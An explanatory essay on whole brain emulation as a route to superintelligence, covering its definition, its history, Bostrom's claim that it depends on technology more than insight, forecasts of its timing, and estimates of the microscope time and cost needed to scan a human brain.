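# Whole brain emulation as a route to superintelligence, and how governing it differs from governing AI

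## What whole brain emulation is

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making machine intelligence by copying a brain. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts and their connections, and run the model. If the copy were faithful enough, it would behave much as the original brain would have. Many people call this "mind uploading". Nobody has done it for a human or any other mammal, and the closest attempts have been on worms, flies and young fish.

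Emulating a brain does not require first working out how thought arises. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a builder needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and knowledge of how each part changes state from one moment to the next. If rhythmic firing across many cells turns out to bind ideas together, a correct model of the cells will produce that rhythm even if its builders did not know to look for it. James Miller, in *Singularity Rising*, compares this to a program that lets a modern computer play old Atari games by reproducing the console. Its user need not know why a particular game has blue dots. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that builders would still need some understanding of the brain to decide which data matter and to recognise when a model has gone wrong.

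The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a guide to the book, lists his five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, the biological enhancement of human minds, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom held that emulation depends more on equipment and less on theoretical insight than AI does, which would make governing the two quite different. The largest AI models now also need vast amounts of hardware, so it is unclear how much of this contrast still holds.

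### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre called an axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Calum Chace, in *Surviving AI*, puts the human brain at around 85 billion neurons, each with perhaps a thousand connections. He compares this to everyone in New York City holding a thousand pieces of string, each leading to a different New Yorker and carrying two hundred signals a second. In his comparison, the brain is equivalent to ten thousand such cities combined.

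A connectome is a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which, and through which synapses. It leaves out a lot, since two neurons with identical wiring can fire at different rates, and two synapses in matching positions can differ in strength.

The wiring also changes. The changes in synapses and neurons that underlie learning and memory are called plasticity. According to *Uploading the Brain*, an article on the neuroscience site BrainFacts, recalling a memory strengthens the connections among the neurons involved, and leaving it unrecalled weakens them. Update rules describe how a neuron and its synapses change over minutes, hours and days. A model with a perfect connectome but no update rules might manage a conversation, but it would form no lasting memory of it.

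### Scanning, translation and running

Scanning means imaging the brain finely enough to see the structures that matter. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a dead brain, either with chemicals or by turning the tissue into a kind of glass, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. This destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom found only one non-invasive method that might work even in principle, the magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) used in hospital scanners. They ruled it out for living brains because water molecules drifting through the tissue blur anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, and the thinnest axons are more than a hundred times finer than that.

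Translation turns the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, corrects distortions, fills in missing patches, follows each neuron through the stack, and marks the synapses and cell types. It then has to estimate quantities that a picture shows only indirectly, such as how strongly one neuron drives another, and pair each cell with a set of equations from a library. Some of those equations simply have the neuron add up its inputs and fire when the total crosses a threshold, while others track the flow of charged particles through channels in the cell's membrane.

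Running means computing the model. The computer steps forward in tiny increments of time, works out the new state of every neuron, and delivers the signals. It also has to supply a body and surroundings, virtual or robotic, so that the emulated brain has something to sense and act on. An emulation may run faster or slower than the brain it came from. (Bostrom calls this stage "simulation", a word with a different job below.)

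*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently, into three capabilities: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and "emulation and embodiment". The notable addition is recording, which requires a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider recordings indispensable, first for setting the model's parameters and later for checking whether the finished model fires as the real tissue did. In their view, a scan of dead tissue therefore provides only part of the data needed.

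### Emulation and simulation

An emulation reproduces the inner workings that cause a system's outputs, while a simulation need only match the outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom define both terms formally for a system whose state x changes under a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if it meets these conditions and F is the same rule as f, apart from how the states are labelled.

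Taken strictly, this standard is too hard for any copy of a brain to meet. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny initial difference between two systems grows until they behave differently. So Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own background noise. The copy may then do things the original did not, as long as the original might have done them.

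Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a large language model trained on one person's diary to illustrate the difference between emulating a brain and imitating a person. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. A stronger language model would guess better but would still have to guess, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

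Recording more of a person's life is of limited help in reconstructing their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a log of a person's every experience and action would total under 2 × 10^14 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths. The log would therefore provide at most about two bits per synapse, and those bits would also have to specify which two neurons each synapse connects.

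A current project shows how easily simulation and emulation can be confused. In November 2026 Stanford University announced plans for what The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes as a digital twin of the human brain. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. One of its instruments, an MRI scanner, measures blood flow and oxygenation, which are indirect signs of activity and too coarse to pick out single neurons. The model could be very useful to neuroscience, but it would still be a simulation, because it would learn to reproduce signals from many brains without containing the wiring of any one of them.

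The definition of emulation leaves open how detailed the copy must be. A program that emulates an old computer can reproduce the bits in memory and ignore the electronics, because the electronics affect the result only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain also has a level, perhaps that of the synapse, below which the details don't matter. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. In an objection recorded in Grace's guide, the physicist Richard Jones argues that a copy would have to include individual molecules and that the project is therefore hopeless, a disagreement that only experiments can settle.

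Zanichelli and colleagues have tried to make the boundary measurable. They rate models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and the amount of plasticity, and set a baseline called a "minimal brain emulation". A model that meets the baseline is a candidate, and judging how faithful it is requires a separate comparison with biological data. They count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. A working model of only some part or function of a brain is a partial emulation.

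### Synthetic and neuromorphic AI

Synthetic AI comes from algorithms and training and copies no brain. Today's language models are the obvious examples. Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, compares emulation to moving existing software onto a new machine, whereas AI researchers have to write the software themselves. (Training has since replaced much of the writing, but the comparison holds: the program still does not come from anyone's head.)

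Neuromorphic AI sits between the two. It borrows some of the brain's working principles without faithfully reproducing any brain. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes it as using "elements cribbed from biology". For example, a laboratory might study scanned cortex, discover how the tissue stores a new fact after a single exposure, and build the same mechanism into an otherwise ordinary AI system. That system would not have any particular person's memories or character. Bostrom thinks emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation.

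Neuromorphic and synthetic AI are not sharply distinct. Neurons first inspired artificial neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, draws partly on theories of animal behaviour. But engineers have long since developed both by their own methods, and calling a modern language model neuromorphic would stretch the term. Emulation is easier to distinguish, because an emulation is always a copy of a particular brain.

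### Three grades of success

For Bostrom's purposes, an emulation only needs to preserve the brain's workings well enough to do intellectual work. It does not have to predict exactly what the original brain would have done next. He distinguishes three grades of emulation.

A high-fidelity emulation keeps the knowledge, skills, capacities and values of the person scanned. An emulated tax lawyer, for example, could continue her work where she left off and would balk at the same requests.

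A distorted emulation could do most of the same intellectual work, but some of its dispositions would be significantly non-human. A distorted copy of the lawyer might draft an excellent contract but lack her scruples, or want things that no person wants. Its good work would therefore be weak evidence that the process had preserved her character.

A generic emulation is more like an infant. It lacks the memories and skills the adult brain had acquired, but it can learn most of what a normal human can. It could not do the lawyer's job until someone had raised it and taught it law, and it might also be distorted.

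Bostrom considers high fidelity achievable eventually but expects the first emulations to be of a lower grade. The 2008 roadmap has a longer scale, starting with a parts list and a complete scan, neither of which he would count as success. Next is a model that shows only brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, then one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and then one recognisable as a particular individual. Whether an emulation would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original, are disputed. Chalmers (2014) examines both questions at length in *Mind Uploading*.

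### History of the idea

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts replacing the cells of a living brain. In 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote what they consider the first careful technical analysis. He predicted that a complete map of the connections in a structure as large as the human brain was "only a few decades away". Nearly four decades later, no one has mapped even a whole mouse brain at that level of detail. The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the subject to a wider public in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes software taking over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron.

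Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to upload themselves before anyone built human-level AI. He predicted a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads. Copying would be fast and cheap, so the number of uploads would grow quickly and wages would fall, even as total wealth rose.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene coined the term "whole brain emulation" on a mailing list in early 2000 to clear up confusion with "mind uploading". He explains in an essay in *The Transhumanist Reader* that "mind uploading" better describes the transfer of a mind from a brain to something else. Koene was a core member of the group that met in Oxford in 2007 to plan a route to the technology, according to MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). The 2008 roadmap that came out of that meeting covered microscopes, software and computers, but set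 aside economics and ethics.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom compared emulation with AI as a rival route to superintelligence and asked which would be better to reach first. Few leading AI researchers saw emulation as a contender. He and Vincent Müller ran a survey, summarised in Grace's guide, that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was among the choices of 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, but of no respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors.

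Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the roadmap in 2025, seventeen years after it appeared, and found large advances in all three capabilities they list. They also estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly towards emulating a brain.

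## The claim that emulation needs technology more than insight

The argument comes from Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, where it runs from page 28 to page 36. It consists of five claims:

1. Emulation needs no conceptual breakthrough. Its builders only have to understand how the brain's basic parts work (p. 30).
2. It does need three advanced technologies, for scanning, translation and running (p. 30).
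3. Insight and technology can partly replace each other. With worse scanners and slower computers, builders need more theory (p. 33).
4. Several of the necessary technologies are visibly missing, so emulation will not succeed for some years (p. 36).
5. Synthetic AI might lack only one insight, so it could arrive by surprise, perhaps on an ordinary computer (pp. 29 and 36).

Bostrom words both forecasts cautiously. He expects no emulation for "the next fifteen years, say", and claims only to be more confident of this than he could be of the same forecast about AI. He says somebody could "in principle" write the crucial AI program on a 2014 personal computer, but thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon work out how.

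### What the builders have to know

Bostrom's first claim goes back to the 2008 roadmap, in which he and Sandberg argued that a team could copy a brain's parts without knowing how those parts produce intelligence.

Hanson defends the same view in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan. Horgan asks how engineers could emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson replies that explanation comes in degrees. People only partly understand muscle, bone, blood and skin, yet engineers have built working replacements for many of the body's systems. For the brain, he thinks it would be enough to understand how each type of cell processes signals.

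The comparison with other organs is helpful but incomplete. The designer of a hearing implant knows roughly what signal the ear should deliver, and can tell when the device's output is wrong. But for most pieces of cortex, nobody knows what the right output is without recording from the living tissue.

There is also no official list of the components an emulation must include, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The article proposes one that contains the wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells, and systems that modulate neurons' activity. A team that left out something important would have a model that did not work, and might not know why. Bostrom gives the example of a roundworm whose 302 neurons researchers had mapped by the mid-1980s, although the map did not show which synapses were excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong they were (p. 35).

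Missing measurements like these are a problem for technology, so they are broadly consistent with Bostrom's claim. Not knowing the rules that govern how the brain's components behave would be a more serious difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that researchers can understand these components well enough to model them accurately. If some component behaved in a way that no existing kind of model captured, emulation would need a conceptual advance.

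Scanning has to be fast as well as detailed. A scanning tunnelling microscope can pick out individual atoms, far more detail than emulation needs, but it would take much too long to scan a brain. Electron microscopes are more practical, though Bostrom thought they would need new ways of staining tissue to show the fine structure of synapses (pp. 31–33). Translation needs more reliable software for tracing neurons and a much larger library of neuron models. Running the emulation needs a powerful computer, but Bostrom expected a basic virtual body and surroundings to be relatively easy to create (p. 31).

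Translation fits awkwardly under the heading of technology. Bostrom's table of requirements includes the mathematical model of how neurons behave as part of translation (p. 32), and better microscopes and software will not produce that model without neuroscience research. Emulation therefore still needs some of the insight it supposedly does without, but the table lists that insight as technology.

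The distinction affects how quickly money could speed up the work. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that computers improve because of large commercial markets, while microscopy and computational neuroscience depend mostly on research funding. A few tasks, such as handling very large numbers of tissue blocks, have hardly any customers apart from people trying to emulate brains. Sandberg and Bostrom expect extra funding to expand scanning and computing facilities fairly easily but to do much less to fill gaps in neuroscience.

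### Trading insight for technology

The less finely builders copy the brain, the more theory they need. If their scanners and computers are poor, they cannot reproduce much of its chemistry and electrical activity, so they have to understand its design well enough to replace the missing detail with something simpler. With excellent scanners and abundant computing power, they could rely more on copying the detail directly (p. 33).

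Sandberg and Bostrom describe a scale with eleven levels of detail. The top level is what they call "classic AI", which represents the brain's functions directly and ignores its cells. Level 4 represents networks of spiking neurons, level 5 the voltages and ion channels of cell membranes, and level 6 the concentrations of chemicals in different parts of the cell. The bottom two levels represent single molecules and quantum interactions. Models nearer the bottom generally need more computing power and less understanding. They also need an enormous number of simple facts, such as the position of each molecule, while models near the top need fewer but much more complicated facts.

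In Bostrom's limiting case, the builders would emulate every elementary particle in the brain using the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum system changes over time. They would need no knowledge of biology, because existing physics would supply all the rules.

Nobody could simulate a whole brain at the quantum level this way. The quantum state of N particles depends on all their positions together, which means 3N coordinates. A computer that stores the state on a crude grid, with ten points for each coordinate, needs 10^(3N) numbers. One particle takes a thousand numbers, two take a million, and twenty-seven take 10^81, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A human brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms. Collecting the data might be even harder than running the model. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the main obstacle at this level may be quantum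 limits on what any scanner can measure.

The realistic options lie well above that. Bostrom guesses that an emulation would model individual neurons, their connections, some of the structure of their dendrites and perhaps a few changing quantities for each synapse. It would track the rough concentrations of signalling chemicals but not their individual molecules (p. 33). In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might work, and two thought that at least the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9, which cover the structure of protein complexes and their location in the cell.

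At any of these levels, the builders replace much of the chemistry with simplified rules, and each simplification risks leaving out detail that matters. A team that is unsure can include more detail than it needs and pay for the extra computing. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to include extra detail because nobody will yet have the experience to know what is safe to leave out.

Cheap computing can only partly substitute for neuroscience, because a more detailed model has more quantities that someone has to measure or work out. Sandberg and Bostrom note that biologically detailed models already tend to have too many free parameters. A faster computer can run such a model but cannot supply those values, so scanning has to improve as well.

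The same scale weakens the contrast between emulation and AI. With "classic AI" at the top and particle physics at the bottom, the two routes differ in how much understanding they replace with data and computing. Bostrom's claim that emulation relies "less on theoretical insight and more on technological capability" than AI is about degree. Where an actual emulation project falls on the scale depends on the level of detail it needs, which nobody has yet established.

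### The last technology to mature

Emulation has the advantage of a clear goal. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted it with AI, where they saw no clear measure of how much work remained. Observers can track progress toward emulation by following improvements in its instruments. For example, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can now record from tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times more than 25 years ago. Bostrom's fifteen-year forecast runs until 2029 and has held so far.

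The remaining time is hard to estimate even when we know what is missing. In a note, Bostrom quotes David Dalrymple, then a doctoral student, who in 2011 expected to finish work on the roundworm in two or three years and said it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020 (pp. 266–267), as it turned out to be.

Bostrom expects the final stage to involve emulating larger and larger brains, perhaps from roundworm to honeybee, mouse, rhesus monkey and human. After the worm, the brains differ mostly in size, so each success would make the next more predictable. But this depends on which of the necessary technologies matures last (p. 35).

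In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) made rough estimates of how emulation might develop by simulating 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario used randomly chosen values for how much detail an emulation needs, how quickly computers improve, how long scanning and neuroscience take, and a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run at that moment, because that is roughly the price at which an emulation would start to compete with a human worker.

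If scanning and neuron models are ready before computing, researchers can emulate small animals but must wait for computers powerful enough to emulate a human. This order gives the most warning, because anyone could compare the falling price of computing with the known amount a human emulation needs. A project willing to run its emulation slowly could still succeed sooner.

The method would already have worked on animals, so several groups would probably know it, and any with enough money could compete. The first emulations would also be expensive. In this case, a million dollars buys between a thousandth of an emulation and one emulation in Sandberg's model, so human workers would not suddenly face millions of cheap rivals.

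If scanning is the last technology to mature, computers and neuron models will already be good enough, but nobody will be able to image a whole human brain in a reasonable time. Bostrom expects warning in this case too, because success depends on building more and faster microscopes. The warning could be shorter than it looks, though. If extra money can expand scanning as easily as Sandberg and Bostrom think, a government that saw a successful mouse emulation could pay to have a human brain scanned much sooner.

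Competition would depend on who had the scanners or could obtain a finished scan. Sandberg suggests that a few brains might become the templates for many emulations. The first scans would be scarce but easy to copy, and there might already be plenty of hardware to run the copies.

Bostrom's argument that emulation would come with warning fails if neuron modelling is the last technology to mature. Researchers would have the scans and the computers, but their models would not work. Bostrom compares such a model to an unconscious brain having a seizure. Once someone fixed the last error, it would become coherent. Even specialists might not have known how many errors remained, and a series of successful animal emulations need not have come first. Sandberg adds that the public might by then have dismissed the field after a long period without apparent progress.

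Such a breakthrough could also come when there is a large hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than a new kind of mind needs when it first appears. In most of Sandberg's scenarios where scanning or neuroscience comes last, a million dollars pays to run fewer than a thousand emulations, but in about a quarter of them it pays to run several billion or more. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the most extreme results, which require the brain to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough to come late.

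Any group with scans and computers could in principle make the final discovery, but Hanson and Shulman (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, disagreed about whether others could then catch up. Shulman thought the leading project could run copies of its own engineers for less than it would cost to hire people. The copies would improve the software, which would allow the same hardware to run more copies, and rivals would fall further behind. Hanson answered that a firm that is good at making emulations is not necessarily good at making them cheaper, and that competitors can invest in research too. He thought emulation was no more likely to produce a single winner than most other technologies that undercut their competitors on price.

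The order in which the technologies mature partly settles this. Shulman's project needs a lot of spare hardware. If computing matures last, there is very little, and an emulated engineer costs about as much as a human one, or more. If neuron modelling matures last, hardware may be plentiful and one team may hold the vital knowledge, so his scenario is much more plausible. Hanson's reply then depends on how quickly that knowledge leaks or others rediscover it.

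The forum post *OpenWorm and differential technological development* treats Hanson's arguments about timing as a reason to support research on modelling cells, ideally by diverting effort from faster computers. Finishing the cell models early makes it more likely that hardware will be the last required technology to arrive.

In Sandberg's main results, hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical data on computing power, neuroscience comes last in 51% and hardware in 32%. He describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. Still, Sandberg is sympathetic to emulation, and his model puts the chance that neuroscience comes last, which would leave little warning, at about a third to a half. That is a substantial exception to the idea that people would see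 emulation coming.

### Taking over a finished design

Grace also questioned how predictable emulation would be. In a comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, she observed that technology usually improves in small steps, but that emulation might be an exception because its builders would be "stealing" a technology instead of designing it. She compared this to trying to steal nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation kept locked up nearby. People might improve their lock-picking tools for years and get none of it, then get all of it after one more improvement.

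Replies to her comment offered other examples of sudden jumps, including the atomic bomb and a cipher called Nimbus. The cipher's designer believed an attacker would have to try all 2^128 possible keys, but less than a year after its publication, someone found an attack that took about 2^10 steps. Nobody could have predicted that by watching computers get faster, so it is a fair analogy for an emulation effort that needs only one last fix to its neuron models.

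Grace is right that emulation could suddenly become much more useful. An emulated mouse would be a major scientific achievement, but neither it nor an emulated monkey could do human work such as accounting. An emulated human would have language, professional skills and everything else the scanned person had learned, without engineers having developed any of these separately. Someone who judged progress by the products on sale might notice almost nothing until human emulation arrived.

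Grace's story doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, because he expects the warning to come from progress in the tools. An observer in the story who watched the lock-picks would know that people were getting closer, even though they hadn't yet produced any nanotechnology. Researchers can also try emulation on smaller brains first. If a team had emulated the brains of a fly, a mouse and a monkey with steadily improving equipment, the human brain would be an obvious next target.

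Cost could also make the change more gradual. If computing is the last technology to mature, the first human emulation might need a billion-dollar project to do the work of one person, and its economic effects would grow as the price fell. A complete human mind might appear with little notice only if neuron modelling matured last, because there might then be no earlier successes with animals and hardware could already be cheap.

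Grace also found it strange that people expected a jump from both emulation and AI, but for entirely different reasons. She wondered whether the two expectations had a common cause or whether she was overestimating how often progress is gradual.

### A single missing insight

The expected jump in AI comes from what Bostrom calls a seed AI, a program that can improve its own design (p. 29). At first it might progress by trial and error or with help from programmers. Eventually it would understand its own workings well enough to write a better version of itself, which could then do the same. Bostrom thought attempts to build a seed AI might fail almost completely until someone added the last critical component. Outside observers would then have no series of partial successes to measure, whereas emulations of animal brains might provide one.

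Bostrom left open whether AI would have to imitate the brain, and compared the question to flight and fire (pp. 28–29). People learned to fly with machines that did not flap their wings, but they first mastered fire by copying what they found in nature.

In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 46% of the conference participants chose full emulation, against 0% of the most-cited AI authors. Only 72 of 111 conference participants and 29 of 100 authors replied (pp. 264–265), and with 29 answers, a result of zero is compatible with support from as many as one in ten. The participants came from two conferences in Oxford, the home of the emulation roadmap, which may have raised their figure. Today's leading AI systems are not copies of brains, which fits the AI authors' scepticism.

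But developers built those systems by training large models on very large amounts of hardware, not by working alone with a clever idea and a home computer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied extra reporting rules to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A desktop computer performing 10^13 operations a second would need about 300,000 years to do that many.

In his 2014 article on five ways to reach superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent substitute for deep mathematical insight in AI. He thought this undesirable because the builders might succeed without fully understanding what they had made. So the trade-off between technology and insight that he described for emulation applies to AI too, and AI companies have relied heavily on hardware.

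Insight has still played a large part in the progress of language models. Ho and colleagues estimated that these models have become more efficient over time. With the same amount of computing, newer models reach a lower loss, meaning they predict text better. Whitfill (2025) discusses this research in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* and warns that the contribution of better algorithms is hard to separate from that of more computing, because developers may choose how much computing to use based on how good their algorithms are.

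If efficiency keeps improving, an ordinary computer may eventually be enough to build what now takes a data centre. Bostrom's statement about what is possible "in principle" would then be correct, but it would still not describe how AI advanced, because the person at that computer would be using methods that others had developed over many years with enormous computing budgets.

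## The data needed to copy a brain

Copying a particular person's brain requires measuring its wiring, because that information exists only in the tissue. Better algorithms can reduce the computing that AI needs, but no algorithm can deduce this wiring. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons in roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. A reasonable working figure for its synapses is 170 trillion, although Zanichelli and colleagues found estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

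The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To trace them, specialists want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres. Researchers can overcome this limit by using electrons instead of light, or by enlarging the tissue before they photograph it.

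### Slicing the brain for electron microscopes

Both methods start with fixation, in which technicians pump preservative through the blood vessels as the animal dies. They then remove the brain and slice it. Slabs about 1 millimetre thick give reliable results, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that larger brains are harder to cut cleanly.

For electron microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in osmium or another heavy metal, which sticks to cell membranes and makes them visible. Older staining methods penetrated large pieces of tissue unevenly. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that newer methods can consistently stain a whole mouse brain, which is about 1/2,400 the size of a human brain.

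A machine then cuts the tissue into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick. A transmission electron microscope sends a beam through each slice, while a scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam over the surface and detects the electrons that come back. Some scanning microscopes shave a thin layer off a block of tissue, image the fresh surface and repeat. The fastest scanning microscopes use 61 or 91 smaller beams, split from one, to image neighbouring patches at the same time.

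Even cutting a brain into slices takes a long time. Collins and colleagues describe GridTape, a system that collects more than 4,000 slices a day on a moving tape, each about 1 square millimetre. That amounts to 0.16 cubic millimetres of tissue a day, so one machine would need 8.6 years for a mouse brain and about 20,000 years for a human one. Wider knives would speed this up, because each slice would cover more tissue.

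Slices also fold, warp and tear, and a lost slice leaves a gap in every neuron that ran through it. If each image covers 20 nanometres of depth, a 1-millimetre length of axon can cross 50,000 images. Software that follows the axon correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time would reach the other end without a mistake in less than 1% of cases.

Electron microscopes show the outline of every cell and the tiny sacs that hold signalling chemicals, but their grey images reveal very little about which molecules are present. Two synapses that look alike may have different receptors, the proteins that respond to a chemical signal. The images also don't show which ion channels a neuron has, which help determine when it fires. Anyone building a model from these images has to infer such properties from the cells' shapes or get them from other experiments.

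### Enlarging the tissue

Expansion microscopy dates from 2015. Technicians fill the fixed tissue with a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and pulls apart the structures inside it while roughly preserving their arrangement. A second gel can enlarge the tissue further. One protocol that Zanichelli and colleagues describe expands the tissue 24-fold in each direction, which lets a standard light microscope show features about 15 nanometres wide. The process takes four to five days.

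LICONN, a method published in 2025, showed that light microscopy can be used to trace neurons in expanded brain tissue. Researchers expanded samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus about 16-fold, stained the proteins and imaged the samples with an ordinary confocal light microscope. The images had an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. Software traced the neurons and people corrected the results, reaching an accuracy similar to that of the best electron microscopy.

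The big advantage of light microscopy is that it provides molecular information. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes attach to chosen proteins, which then light up in different colours. The LICONN team labelled proteins typical of excitatory and inhibitory synapses to tell the two apart. It also found gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopy often misses. The team then trained a model to predict the positions of some synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone. If this works broadly, researchers could skip some of the staining.

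Antibodies reveal only the proteins researchers choose to look for. Existing methods can show about 20 proteins in expanded tissue, and nobody knows how many an emulation needs. Asimov Press suggests that hundreds of different molecular labels might be necessary.

Expansion also creates problems. The gel can distort over long distances or tear when handled. Collins and colleagues calculate that a human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it into pieces before or after expansion. Published protocols typically expand sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick, and a whole brain contains a great many of those.

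X-rays can image thicker pieces of tissue without slicing them. An international project called SYNAPSE plans to map a whole human brain this way, and has reached 1 cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, one machine could cover the brain in a little over two years. But its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, so each has the volume of 27,000 of the 10-nanometre voxels used in connectomics. The map would show where cells are and where long fibres run, but not individual synapses. Other X-ray experiments have resolved synapses, though only in small samples.

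### Microscope time for a human brain

One cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels that are 10 nanometres wide, so a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10^21. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a 91-beam electron microscope can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but only 100 to 200 million on average once they allow for stoppages and changes of sample. At 200 million a second, one microscope records about 6.3 × 10^15 voxels a year, which is 6.3 cubic millimetres of tissue. The time for a human brain is then:

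1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 6.3 mm³ per year ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

At 100 million voxels a second, it is 380,000. At the faster rate, imaging a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take one microscope about 80 years, or 20 microscopes four years. The mouse figure is a projection, since nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

Speeds on real tissue have been lower. The largest human sample imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring is about 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. A 61-beam microscope costing about $4 million took 326 days to image it. Collins and colleagues calculate that a whole brain would take 1.05 million microscope-years at that speed.

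Cheaper electron microscopes might do better. A group at Princeton adapted second-hand instruments, at about $500,000 each, so that the beam covers nine patches before the sample has to move. Collins and colleagues estimate that one of these would take 333,333 years to image a human brain, which seems to assume that it never stops. If it ran 65% of the time, as the builders expected, it would take about 490,000 years.

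LICONN took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year and need roughly 890,000 years for a human brain. However, the team used a fairly slow, general-purpose microscope. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue and photograph it all at once, can already collect voxels about 56 times as fast, though not yet at the resolution needed to trace every neuron. Combining that speed with LICONN's tissue preparation would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

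| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61-beam electron microscope | 1.1 mm³ | 1,050,000 | Speed achieved on human cortex |
| 91-beam electron microscope at 200 million voxels a second | 6.3 mm³ | 190,000 | Projection from current machines |
| LICONN with a confocal microscope | 1.35 mm³ | 890,000 | Speed achieved on a tiny mouse sample |
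| LICONN-style tissue with faster optics | about 75 mm³ | 16,000 | Nobody has yet combined the two |

The difference in cost is just as large. If an electron microscope lasts five years, 190,000 microscope-years require 38,000 machines. At $4 million each, they would cost about $150 billion before maintenance. The Princeton design would need more machines but lower the total to about $50 billion. Asimov Press, scaling up from a mouse, estimates about $100 billion for a first human wiring map and tens of billions for later ones.

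Imaging a whole brain in one year with expansion microscopy would take 16,000 light-sheet microscopes, which would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each. Spreading the work over five years would take 3,200 microscopes and cost $800 million. Either order would be large enough for a government to notice. These prices leave out the laboratory work. If the brain makes 1.2 million blocks and each takes two hours to prepare, that work would occupy 1,200 people for a year. Staining and imaging every block four times would also take four times as much microscope time.

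Expansion microscopy could make scanning a human brain more than ten times cheaper, but only if it works on much larger pieces of tissue and with much faster microscopes. The figure of 16,000 microscope-years is based on both assumptions.

### Raw images and extracted wiring

At one byte per voxel, uncompressed images of a human brain would take up about 1.2 zettabytes (1.2 × 10^21 bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's digital storage could hold about 16 zettabytes in 2025, so one scan would fill about 7.5% of it. At two bytes per voxel, it would fill about 15%.

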